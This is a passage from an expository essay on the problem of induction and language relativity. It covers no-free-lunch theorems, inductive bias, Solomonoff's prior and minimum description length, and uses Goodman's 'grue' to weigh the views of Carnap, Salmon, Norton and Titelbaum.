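The uniform average makes strong assumptions, even though it seems to express ignorance. With a thousand kinds of berry, it gives a probability of more than 99% that between 450 and 550 of them are safe. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, calls people who adopt this average strongly biased because they are certain in advance that induction will fail.

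The learners' average errors differ when the worlds are weighted by m-star, which favours uniform worlds. The learner that copies the blue label has an average error of 1/3, the one that reverses it has 2/3, and the one that always guesses "safe" still has 1/2. Each figure is the total weight of the rows in which that learner is wrong. Wolpert gives a general version of this calculation and concludes that a learner does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it faces.

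### Does the uniform average matter?

Critics soon replied that there was no special reason to use Wolpert's average. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues said in 1995 that it defines a universe in which nobody can learn anything, which would explain why all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert had argued that anyone who prefers one learner to another must first show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert should have justified the uniform distribution, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to all possible learning problems.

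Wolpert now describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving theorems, not as something to believe. He also has a theorem that averages over distributions instead of individual problems. According to this theorem, a method that beats another under some distributions does correspondingly worse under the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same objection applies here, since counting all the distributions equally still needs a justification.

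A weaker theorem, which involves no averaging, is that every learner that takes only data does badly on some problem on which another learner does well. For example, the learner that copies the blue label fails if only the black berries are poisonous, while a learner that always guesses "poisonous" succeeds. This version supports the main lesson researchers draw from the theorems, that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

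The critics are right that nobody has to accept the uniform average, but anyone who rejects it in order to learn has to treat some vocabulary as better than its rivals. Suppose we swap the words "safe" and "poisonous" for black berries only, much as "grue" swaps green and blue for emeralds not examined before t. "All safe" then becomes "safe, safe, poisonous", so a person who applies m-star in the new vocabulary favours a different pattern. By making such swaps for different berries, we can turn any row of the table into any other. The uniform average is therefore the only one that gives the same answers after every swap. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same connection with Goodman, arguing that before any induction begins, people choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past.

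### Guarantees relative to a class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate classifiers, which they call a model or hypothesis class. The user expresses a bias by choosing the class. It then makes sense to ask how well the method performs relative to that choice.

Their simplest example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Suppose that the examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. If the class contains N classifiers and there are n examples, the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best one in the class by at most

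√(log N / 2n),

where the logarithm is natural. With a million classifiers and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.08. The opposite method, which picks the classifier with the most mistakes, comes equally close to the worst classifier in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it would be absurd to call the two methods equally justified.

This guarantee holds for every source of data, and it is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. When there are far more inputs than examples and the uniform average applies, the best and worst classifiers in such a class both have errors close to 1/2. The method still finds nearly the best classifier, but that classifier predicts only about as well as guessing.

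The guarantee also leaves open which class to use. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with numbers from 0 to 18, in which arithmetic wraps around after 18. A function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0. But

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits the same three values and gives 9. The function f belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members. The function g belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361. The guarantee depends only on the size of the class, so it treats the two classes alike.

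We can even swap the forms of the two classes by recording y − x³ + 4x² instead of the output y. Anyone who knows x can convert one record into the other, so no information is lost or added. In the new records, the members of g's class are straight lines, and those of f's class are cubics. The guarantee survives the change because it favors neither class. Whoever chooses a class has to supply a preference between them, and "use straight lines" refers to a different class in each set of records.

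The assumption about independent draws also excludes Goodman's problem. If all the examples are emeralds examined before t, they are not a random sample from a source that includes later ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### A shared bias towards simplicity

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this reply is harder to apply to neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so one can infer little about its bias from the class of functions it searches. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which reaches only some of the many parameter settings that fit the data.

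Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argued that the theorem may not restrict machine learning much in practice. Nearly all possible data sets of a given length are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can produce them, but real data sets are rarely incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues argued that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have a bias suited to that structure.

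Later work examines the source of this bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that networks with random weights strongly favour simple functions. It reports a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues in which a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Moving the networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened the bias and made them generalise worse. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that the common training practice of preferring small weights is itself a strong preference for functions that short programs can compute.

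Making all settings of an artificial neuron equally probable can make some functions more probable than others. For example, a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings, and with 16 of them the neuron gives the same answer whatever the input. The next table compares the probabilities of some functions when all 16 possible functions are equally probable and when all 27 settings are. In the last column, the second input is whether x₁ and x₂ differ, instead of x₂.

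| Function | Equal weight on functions | Equal weight on settings, inputs x₁ and x₂ | Equal weight on settings, inputs x₁ and "differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to everything | 2/16 | 16/27 | 16/27 |
| "x₂ is 1" | 1/16 | 1/27 | 0 |
| "x₁ and x₂ differ" | 1/16 | 0 | 1/27 |

The neuron strongly favours constant functions under both encodings, but it can compute "x₂ is 1" only under the first and "x₁ and x₂ differ" only under the second. A larger network can compute both functions under either encoding, so its bias need not depend so strongly on the encoding. But that bias is still over functions of the inputs its designers chose.

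Some kinds of structure are less sensitive to the choice of representation. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) shows that a form of noisy training lets shallow networks discover when a label depends on only one or a few directions in the input. Rotating the input coordinates preserves this structure, but a non-linear change of coordinates can destroy it. The paper also notes that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no method can succeed on every problem, but many important problems may still have structure a network can learn.

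Simplicity also plays a different role here than in learning theory. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the classical theorems concern simple classes, meaning those that can't fit every possible sample. According to the newer explanations, training picks a simple individual function from an enormous class. No theorem connects the simplicity of a function with success on new data, so Sterkenburg and colleagues regard the claim that it helps as a substantive assumption.

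Goldblum and colleagues can answer that the assumption is empirical and supported by many past problems. Ebtekar and colleagues reply with a no-free-lunch theorem for learning from past problems. Under equal weights, even complete knowledge of the earlier problems gives no information about the next one. They apply this to evolution by imagining creatures that each compute a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18 and die if they give a wrong answer. After three days with three different inputs, every survivor has answered all three correctly. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will get a new input right on the fourth day.

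This shows that experience can't justify a bias without relying on an earlier one. It doesn't refute Goldblum and colleagues' explanation of why networks work, which is only that real problems are in fact mostly simple. But that explanation needs a definition of "simple". Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of the function that rounds a number down to a multiple of ten. It is trivial in decimal, where it just replaces the last digit with a 0, but a learner that prefers low-degree polynomials does very badly on it. They also note that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, because there is always a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior makes most probable.

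## Description length and the choice of programming language

Algorithmic information theory calls an object simple if a short computer program can produce it, a definition that doesn't mention decimals, polynomials or colours. A one-line program can print a million zeros, but most strings of that length can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this idea independently in the 1960s. All three knew that a program's length depends on the programming language, and their main theorem limits how much the choice of language can change it.

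### A translator of fixed length

Suppose a machine U reads a string of bits, the program, and prints another string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x relative to U is

K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program that makes U print x.

A machine U is universal if it can simulate every other machine. That is, for each machine V there is a fixed string v, called the translator, such that for every program p, U behaves on v followed by p as V behaves on p.

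The invariance theorem follows in a few lines. Take the shortest program that makes V print x and put v in front of it. U then prints x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of v. If V is universal too, the same argument works in the other direction with another translator. If c is the length of the longer translator, then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, suggest constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, recalling that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into a few kilobytes.

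Even a much smaller constant can matter. Bauwens and colleagues discuss using complexity to test whether a coin is fair. If 1,000 tosses have a complexity of only 900 bits, the test gives a p-value of about 2^−100. In a language that adds 100 bits to the complexity, the same tosses give no evidence against fairness.

The theorem also requires us to choose the machines before the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the difference in complexity per bit between two fixed machines goes to zero as the sequence grows. For a fixed sequence, however, we can find two machines that differ by any amount. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the example of a machine that prints a particular string of a million random bits if its program is "0". If the program starts with "1", the machine runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. This machine is universal,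 but its one-bit program produces a string that needs about a million bits on the ordinary machine.

### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff turned program length into a prior by imagining a universal machine that receives random bits as its program. The random bits begin with a particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that the machine's output begins with it, and conditioning on the sequence gives predictions for the next bit. This prior amounts to a weighted average of all computable hypotheses, in which a hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of about 2^−K.

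The prior has an impressive guarantee. Let P be the weighted average and Q the true hypothesis, with weight w. Since w × Q(x) is one of the terms that make up P(x), P(x) is at least w × Q(x), and so

−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) − log₂ w.

Suppose the predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The left side is then its total loss. However long the sequence, this is at most −log₂ w, or about K bits, more than the loss of someone who knew Q from the start.

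If Q is a definite sequence, a wrong guess means the correct bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least one bit. A predictor therefore makes at most about 100 errors in total on a sequence with a 100-bit program. But the first 100 predictions could all be wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this bound guarantees nothing while the data are shorter than the program.

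*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates how the weights change when the machine changes. If the complexities differ by at most c bits, each weight changes by a factor of at most 4^c after the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and the same limit applies to the odds between two hypotheses. With c = 10, the odds can change by a factor of about a million. If the hypotheses are "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin is fair", each head doubles the odds of the first, so 20 heads offset the largest possible change when c = 10, and 20,000 heads do so when c = 10,000.

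### Two machines and the emeralds

More data can't correct the odds if both hypotheses predict the same data. Suppose we record each green emerald as 1 and each blue one as 0, and t falls after the thousandth emerald. "All green" is then an endless sequence of 1s, and "all grue" is a thousand 1s followed by endless 0s. Suppose also that on machine A the shortest program for "all green" is 10 bits long and the shortest for "all grue" is 25 bits long, because it also has to specify when to switch.

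Machine B runs every program as A would, but flips each output bit after the thousandth. B is universal, because it can print any sequence A can when given A's program for the same sequence with those later bits flipped. On B, the 10-bit program prints "all grue" and the 25-bit program prints "all green".

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for "all green" | 10 bits | 25 bits |
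| Shortest program for "all grue" | 25 bits | 10 bits |
| Odds before any emeralds | 32,768 to 1 for green | 32,768 to 1 for grue |
| Odds after 1,000 green emeralds | 32,768 to 1 for green | 32,768 to 1 for grue |

If the 1,001st emerald is green too, it refutes "all grue" on both machines. The error bound holds for users of B, who will make at most about 25 mistakes if all emeralds are green, but it doesn't guarantee that they predict that emerald correctly.

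Solomonoff's prior does limit how often this can happen. The weights add up to at most 1, and "all green" has a weight of about 2^−25 on B, so at most about 34 million switching points can have a greater weight. B favours "all green" over a switch at any of the infinitely many other points. For any given t, some machine favours grue, but no single machine does so for every t.

### The search for a natural machine

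Machine B looks contrived because its description mentions the thousandth bit, but someone who started with B would describe machine A as the one that flips B's output after the thousandth bit. Similarly, people who start with Goodman's term "grue" need a date to define "green".

Müller looked for a test of naturalness that doesn't start from any particular machine. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The odd machine in his example needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million to imitate it. So he let the universal machines imitate each other at random. Each random bit of input turns the current machine into the one it will imitate on the input that follows. If this random walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights.

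No such shares exist. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal machines, each more likely than the last to lead to the next. A walk that starts on the chain follows it forever with probability greater than 0.28, and the long-run share of every machine is zero.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If we recode the output of every machine in the same reversible way, the machines imitate each other exactly as before. B is A with its output recoded, so a test based only on imitation must treat them alike. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but recoding such a set produces another that could equally be called the natural one. Müller compares this to two physicists describing a gas, one listing the particles' positions before their velocities and the other doing the reverse. He concludes that all similar attempts must fail. This is essentially Goodman's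 argument about vocabularies, applied to computers.

Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues would choose it by agreement. People could keep using their favourite programming languages, provided they counted the interpreters as part of their background information. Jeffreys came to a similar view of priors. An agreement would stop people from disagreeing about the emeralds, but it wouldn't give them a reason to expect green ones.

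*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness, but it leaves no prediction about the 1,001st emerald. Solomonoff long thought the dependence on a machine was a serious flaw. He later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective but unavoidable way of including prior information.

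### Priors that experience doesn't correct

Users of B discover their mistake after t, because their predictions don't affect which emeralds they see. But an agent whose actions affect what it observes may never get the evidence it needs to discover a mistake. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a prior like Solomonoff's.

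"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) takes any computable policy and constructs a prior that gives nearly all its weight to an environment that punishes departures from that policy. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward after any other action. The prior is still universal, because every other computable environment keeps some weight. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so, and therefore never discovers that other actions aren't actually punished. In a game that rewards correct predictions, such an agent could keep getting only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

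Requiring that good machines be easy to run on the chosen machine wouldn't exclude this prior, because if ε is 0.001, running the ordinary machine on the bad machine takes only 10 extra bits. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem. An agent that explores more eventually does well on average whatever the machine, but it has to try actions that it predicts are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

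### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Some writers have seen Solomonoff's theorem as a proof that following this advice leads to the truth, because his predictors favour sequences with short programs and converge to the truth whenever the data come from a computable source.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, rejects this argument. The proof of the error bound requires only that the true hypothesis have positive weight, whatever its program length, so any other weighted average of the same hypotheses has a bound of the same form. He also relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a prior that a program can approximate from below and that gives positive weight to every hypothesis that can be approximated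 in this way. On his reading, using Solomonoff's predictors means assuming that the source is computable in this weak sense, and the error bound shows that they succeed if it is.

A defender could correctly reply that the predictor learns simple truths faster, because the bound is smaller for simple hypotheses. But every prior has smaller bounds for the hypotheses to which it assigns higher probability. On machine B, the bound is 10 bits for "all grue" and 25 bits for "all green".

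No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, which weakens the guarantee further. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that always prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though the sequence is computable. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this limitation against the usual reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. The reply depends on convergence, but computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor don't always converge with one another.

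### Codes with the smallest worst-case regret

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle does not use a universal machine. A statistician chooses a model class, such as all coins with a fixed probability of heads, and builds a code from it. *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection* (2012) defines the regret of a code as the number of extra bits it needs compared with the member of the class that fits the data best. The normalised maximum likelihood code minimises the largest possible regret.

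To construct this code for two tosses, we find the highest probability that any coin gives to each sequence, which is 1 for two heads or two tails and 1/4 for each mixed sequence. The four values add up to 2.5, so we divide each by 2.5 to get probabilities that sum to 1. The next table compares the result with a uniform prior over the coin's bias.

| Sequence | Best coin in hindsight | Normalised maximum likelihood | Regret in bits | Uniform prior | Regret in bits |
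|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 1.58 |

The regret is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits, for every sequence. No code has a smaller worst-case regret, because making one sequence more probable makes another less probable and increases the regret for that other sequence.

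This code doesn't depend on how we write the coin's bias. The class contains the same coins whether we label them by probability or by log-odds, so the best fit to each sequence is the same. But like Jeffreys's rule, the code depends on the plan of the experiment. The probability that the first two tosses are heads is 0.4 if two tosses are planned and 0.397 if three are planned.

For many classes, such as normal distributions with an unrestricted mean, the total we divide by is infinite. *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) lists the usual fixes, which include restricting the class and putting weights on the parameter values. Someone has to choose the restriction or the weights, much as they would choose a prior.

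Someone also has to choose the model classes. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) describes the principle as picking, from a given set of classes, the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Suppose the set contains two classes, one in which each emerald has the same unknown probability of being green, and one in which each has the same unknown probability of being grue. For a thousand green emeralds examined before t, both classes give a description of about 5.3 bits. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer either class, although they lead to opposite predictions about the first emerald examined after t.

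## Is language relativity a fatal flaw?

Preferring the shortest description of a thousand green emeralds did not help us choose between "green" and "grue". Philosophers call a method language relative when its answers depend on the vocabulary like this. Some see this as a reason to give up on formal rules of induction. Others think people can choose a language much as they choose any other tool, as long as they are open about the choice.

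### Salmon's criterion

Salmon set out to justify the very old rule of expecting that if a proportion m/n of the things observed so far have some property, about the same proportion will have it in the long run. His teacher Hans Reichenbach had argued that if the proportion approaches a limit at all, anyone who keeps applying this rule will eventually get as close to the limit as she likes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* explains, infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. Adding a correction to m/n preserves the guarantee, provided the correction shrinks to zero as n grows. Carnap's formula with a fixed, finite λ adds such a correction.

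Salmon looked for conditions that would eliminate the rival rules. The first two require that no estimate be negative and that the estimates for a complete set of mutually exclusive properties add up to 1. The third, linguistic invariance, requires a rule to give equivalent hypotheses the same support from equivalent evidence, whatever language expresses them. This is hard to argue with, since support should depend on the content of the evidence and not on its wording.

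In 1961 Salmon argued that the criterion eliminates every method in Carnap's continuum except the one with λ = 0, which is Salmon's own rule. For any other λ, the probability that the next thing is red depends on how many colour words the language has. When λ is 0, that number drops out of the formula, so the probability is the observed proportion of red things in every language.

According to Halpern and Koller, Stephen Barker found that Salmon's rule also fails the test. The failure is easy to see with "grue", because the rule predicts both that later emeralds will be green and that they will be grue, which for later emeralds means blue. In 1963 Salmon restricted the predicates the rule applies to, but this amounts to choosing a vocabulary.

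Ian Hacking showed that Salmon's conditions, even when strengthened, single out the rule only if one adds exchangeability, the requirement that the order of the observations makes no difference. Salmon identified probabilities with long-run frequencies, so for him exchangeability was a factual claim about the things under study, and nobody could know it was true before making any inductions. Salmon eventually suggested adopting it as a wager and testing it later.

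### Norton's local facts

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, thinks that factual claims were always doing the work. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so presumably all of them do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form. The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, while "wax" covers a whole family of mixtures. (Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulfur, come in several forms with different melting points.)

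On this view, which Norton sums up as "All induction is local", facts about a particular subject license inductions about that subject only, and no universal rule licenses any.

Norton's *No Place to Stand* (2021) explains why a rule without such facts goes wrong. Police know that an art thief is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh, and then learn that the city is an Atlantic port. This rules out Pittsburgh and leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. If the police then list possible hideouts, with 10 in Boston, 30 in New York and 10 in Philadelphia, New York's probability rises to 0.6. If they also divide every New York hideout into four corners, it rises to 120/140, or 0.86.

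Norton proves that if a rule uses only the deductive relations among the listed propositions, someone can always find further subdivisions that keep its answers from settling down, unless the rule ends up giving the same strength of support everywhere. The police can stop subdividing at hideouts and refuse to count corners, but their reason for stopping is a belief about thieves, which has to come from outside the rule.

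The obvious worry is that "samples of an element are generally uniform" is itself a generalisation. Worrall (2010), in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, argues that local inductions are cogent only if they involve general principles, and that justifying those principles may bring back the usual problems of induction. Norton can reply that chemists learned about the uniformity of elements through other inductions, which other facts licensed. Bartha, in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees with Norton that there is no universal scheme for reasoning by analogy, but thinks that criteria close to formal ones are needed alongside the facts.

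"Grue" also raises a problem here. We can construct a grue-like version of the claim about elements, on which samples tested after t melt at a different temperature, and it will fit every test made before t. Norton can say that the ordinary claim is true and the grue-like one false, and he holds that a licensing fact justifies an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it. This may explain what makes an induction sound, but it doesn't help a chemist decide which claim to believe.

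### What Titelbaum proved

In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) argues that the difficulty isn't confined to formal rules. He considers judgements of the form "evidence e favours hypothesis h₁ over hypothesis h₂". These judgements needn't involve probabilities, and some pairs of hypotheses may be impossible to compare. He assumes only that if e favours h₁ over h₂, it doesn't also favour h₂ over h₁. He then defines two further conditions.

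The first, substantivity, is that evidence must sometimes favour one hypothesis over another even when the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent, meaning that any combination of true and false is possible for the three. Otherwise, we could learn little from evidence beyond what it entails.

The second is identical treatment of predicates. If swapping some predicates turns h₁ and h₂ into each other and leaves e equivalent to the original, then e favours neither hypothesis.

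Titelbaum proves that no favouring relation satisfies both conditions. The proof requires languages that can express the three statements and whose basic statements are logically independent. It also assumes that there is always another independent property to add to the vocabulary.

A simplified version of one of his examples shows how the proof works. Someone draws a number from 1 to 10, and we learn that it is at most 5. This seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is from 4 to 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are from 4 to 7.

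| | Odd only | From 4 to 7 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 | 1, 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| More than 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8, 10 |

We can now split 4 into "4 on a rainy day" and "4 on a dry day", then swap 1 with the rainy 4, 3 with the dry 4, and 9 with 6, leaving the other outcomes fixed. This exchanges "odd" and "from 4 to 7" without affecting "at most 5". If we also split 8 and 10 into seven outcomes between them, there are sixteen outcomes, enough for a language with four yes-or-no predicates in which the exchange swaps two of the predicates. The two hypotheses have the same form in that language, so a relation that treats predicates alike cannot favour either. Titelbaum gives a recipe for building such a language for any three logically independent statements.

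The recipe still applies if someone raises the natural objection that a rainy 4 is less probable than a 1 because the draw was random. That randomness is further evidence, so we can add it to e and apply the recipe again to the longer statement.

The theorem allows evidence to favour some hypotheses beyond what the evidence entails, but only if the favouring relation treats some properties as special before any evidence comes in.

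Titelbaum considers whether the evidence itself could reveal which properties are special. He imagines a man called Pedro who tries to list the special properties from his evidence and then uses the list to judge hypotheses. However subtle its steps, Pedro's procedure takes in evidence and two hypotheses and returns a verdict. It is therefore a favouring relation too, and if it is substantive, it already treats some properties as special.

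Titelbaum sees three possible solutions to this problem. One is to say that people can tell which properties are special by reason alone. He finds this implausible, partly because such judgements have changed. For centuries Aristotelian physicists thought that inanimate objects naturally moved in a straight line below the Moon and in a circle in the heavens. They saw nothing suspicious about a law that changed at a particular place.

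Another response is that some properties really are special, but people cannot find out which evidence favours what. Titelbaum objects that this would let people learn too much without doing any empirical work. Suppose a chemist in Lavoisier's time has evidence that favours neither the oxygen theory nor the phlogiston theory. On this view, if oxygen is a natural kind, she is justified in predicting that an imagined experiment will turn out as the oxygen theory says. After imagining enough experiments, she could justifiably conclude that the theory is true without having carried out any of them. Norton's unknown licensing facts seem open to a similar objection.

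Titelbaum's preferred response is to admit that what the evidence favours also depends on something about the person, such as her language or her prior. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence can then rationally disagree.

### Convention, evidence or prior

Carnap was willing to accept something like this relativity. He thought that once people have adopted a language, questions within it have right and wrong answers, but that adopting the language is a practical decision. They can judge the language by whether it is convenient and fruitful, and change it if it isn't. But the decision can't be kept separate from what they believe. If a bridge is safe with probability 0.99 in one language and 0.6 in another, an engineer who chooses between the languages is also choosing how confident to be that the bridge is safe.

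The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a form of objective Bayesianism in which a person's probabilities should fit her evidence and otherwise be as even as possible. These probabilities therefore depend on her language. Williamson argues that this dependence is justified because a language carries information about the world. People tend to keep words that serve them well, so the vocabulary a person inherits reflects some of the experience of earlier speakers.

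This is plausible for some vocabularies. Physicists learned from experiments to count the states of photons in the Bose–Einstein way. But Titelbaum's chemists had both "phlogiston" and "oxygen" in their vocabulary, and they were trying to find out, among other things, which language suited the world. The older word turned out to be the worse one. And no experience before t could have shown that "green" served people better than "grue" would have. If a language carries information, it would be safer to state that information and condition on it, so that others can ask whether it is true.

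Subjective Bayesians put the choice into the prior instead. Halpern and Koller point out that someone with definite beliefs about an object's location will write them differently in Cartesian and polar coordinates. Both formulas describe the same opinion, so they lead to the same conclusions. This removes the dependence on coordinates, but people may still start from different opinions. Subjective Bayesians usually offer the reassurance that these people will end up agreeing.

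### When opinions converge

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known theorem behind this reassurance. Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same endless sequence of observations. If every event that has a positive probability for Ann also has one for Ben, then Ann should be certain that their probabilities for the rest of the sequence will eventually become, and remain, as close as anyone likes. For Ben to be certain of this too, the condition must also hold in the other direction, so that they agree about which events have probability zero.

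Carnap's two measures violate this condition. With one predicate F and infinitely many individuals, a person who uses m-dagger is certain that exactly half of them will be F in the long run, while a person who uses m-star gives that exact proportion probability zero. If 70% of the first ten thousand individuals are F, the first person still gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being F, while the second gives it about 0.7.

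"Green" and "grue" satisfy the condition, but this doesn't help before t. Suppose Ann gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 0.9 and "all emeralds are grue" 0.1, and Ben does the reverse. After a thousand green emeralds, all examined before t, their probabilities are unchanged. The first emerald examined after t will bring them into agreement, as the theorem requires. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and t can be as late as we like.

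Some disagreements persist however much evidence comes in. Call a thing "grue-forever" if it is green and someone examines it, or blue and nobody ever does. Every emerald that anyone examines will fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue-forever" equally well. The theorem covers only events that show up in the sequence of observations, and the colour of an emerald that nobody ever examines is not one of them. Ann and Ben can therefore go on disagreeing about that colour, however many stones they see.

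### Two agents looking at a tree

The case of the two agents with different sensors tests these views when there is no evidence. Suppose a tree of known height is between 10 and 100 metres away. One agent has a rangefinder, and the other has a camera in which the height of the tree's image halves whenever the distance doubles. Neither agent has switched on its device yet.

The agent with the rangefinder spreads its probability evenly over distances and gives "within 20 metres" a probability of 10/90, or 0.11. The agent with the camera spreads its probability evenly over image heights and gives 0.56. Halpern and Koller noticed the oddity that agents who swapped sensors would also swap opinions. There is also a practical objection. An agent that changed its probability with its device could pay 56 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the tree is within 20 metres, swap the camera for the rangefinder,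 and sell the bet back for 11 cents. It would lose 45 cents wherever the tree was.

Williamson's view gives a better answer if the sensors were chosen for a reason. An engineer might fit a camera because the robot will work among nearby trees, and a robot that knows this has learned something about distances. But the evidence is then the engineer's decision, which would still be evidence if the robot lost the camera. If a coin toss had decided which robot got which device, the robots could learn nothing about distances from the devices they were given.

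Subjective Bayesians can allow the agents to disagree about the tree's distance, but the agents shouldn't disagree merely because they have different sensors. An agent that thinks the tree is probably close can work out what that implies about image heights and keep its opinion when it changes devices. A theory on which vocabulary alone determines the prior gets this case wrong.

### Four tests for a tolerable choice

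Every method leaves some choices to its user. A choice is easier to tolerate if the user can state it openly, if she can defend a default, if evidence can correct it, and if the answer changes little across reasonable options. The table applies these tests to the λ in Carnap's formula, for a doctor who has seen 70 of 100 patients recover, and to the universal machine in Solomonoff's method, for someone predicting the color of the first emerald after t.

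| Test | Carnap's λ | Solomonoff's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user state it? | Yes, as one number | Yes, as a full specification |
| Is there a defensible default? | 1 (Jeffreys) or 2 (uniform) | Only relative to some other machine, or by agreement |
| Can evidence correct it? | Yes, including results from other treatments | Not before t |
| How far does the answer move? | From 0.698 to 0.682 as λ goes from 1 to 10 | From almost certainly green to almost certainly blue |

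The size of λ expresses how close to a half the doctor expects recovery rates to be, so she can correct it by looking up the recovery rates for other treatments. But λ fails the last test if she has seen too few patients. If she has seen only three and all of them recovered, the probability that the next one will recover is 0.88 with λ = 1 and 0.62 with λ = 10.

Language relativity remains a problem for Solomonoff's method when data are scarce, since even ordinary programming languages may differ by enough bits to outweigh a long run of coin tosses. It is less of a problem in the emerald case. Ordinary languages would probably all make "all green" the shorter program, and a defender of the method can fairly say that nobody would reasonably use a machine that flips its output after the thousandth emerald.

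The defender's reply also depends on the word "reasonable", and those who think the flaw is fatal can raise this point against λ too. Suppose the doctor replaces "recovers" with a word that applies to the first 100 patients if they recover and to later patients if they don't. With λ = 2, the formula gives the next patient a probability of recovery of 0.30 instead of 0.70. So λ passes the tests only because the doctor has already chosen which predicate to use, and Titelbaum's theorem implies that she can't have made that choice from her evidence alone. If she states her vocabulary, her readers can see what she assumed, but that doesn't give them a reason to assume it too.

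The best reply to the charge that language relativity is a fatal flaw is that the theorem applies equally to a doctor who uses no formula and relies on experience. Giving up formal methods would leave the dependence in place and make it harder to find. Titelbaum considers the problem serious for anyone who claims, as Carnap did in the 1940s, that logic and the evidence determine how far a hypothesis is supported, but much less serious for someone who admits that she started with an opinion.

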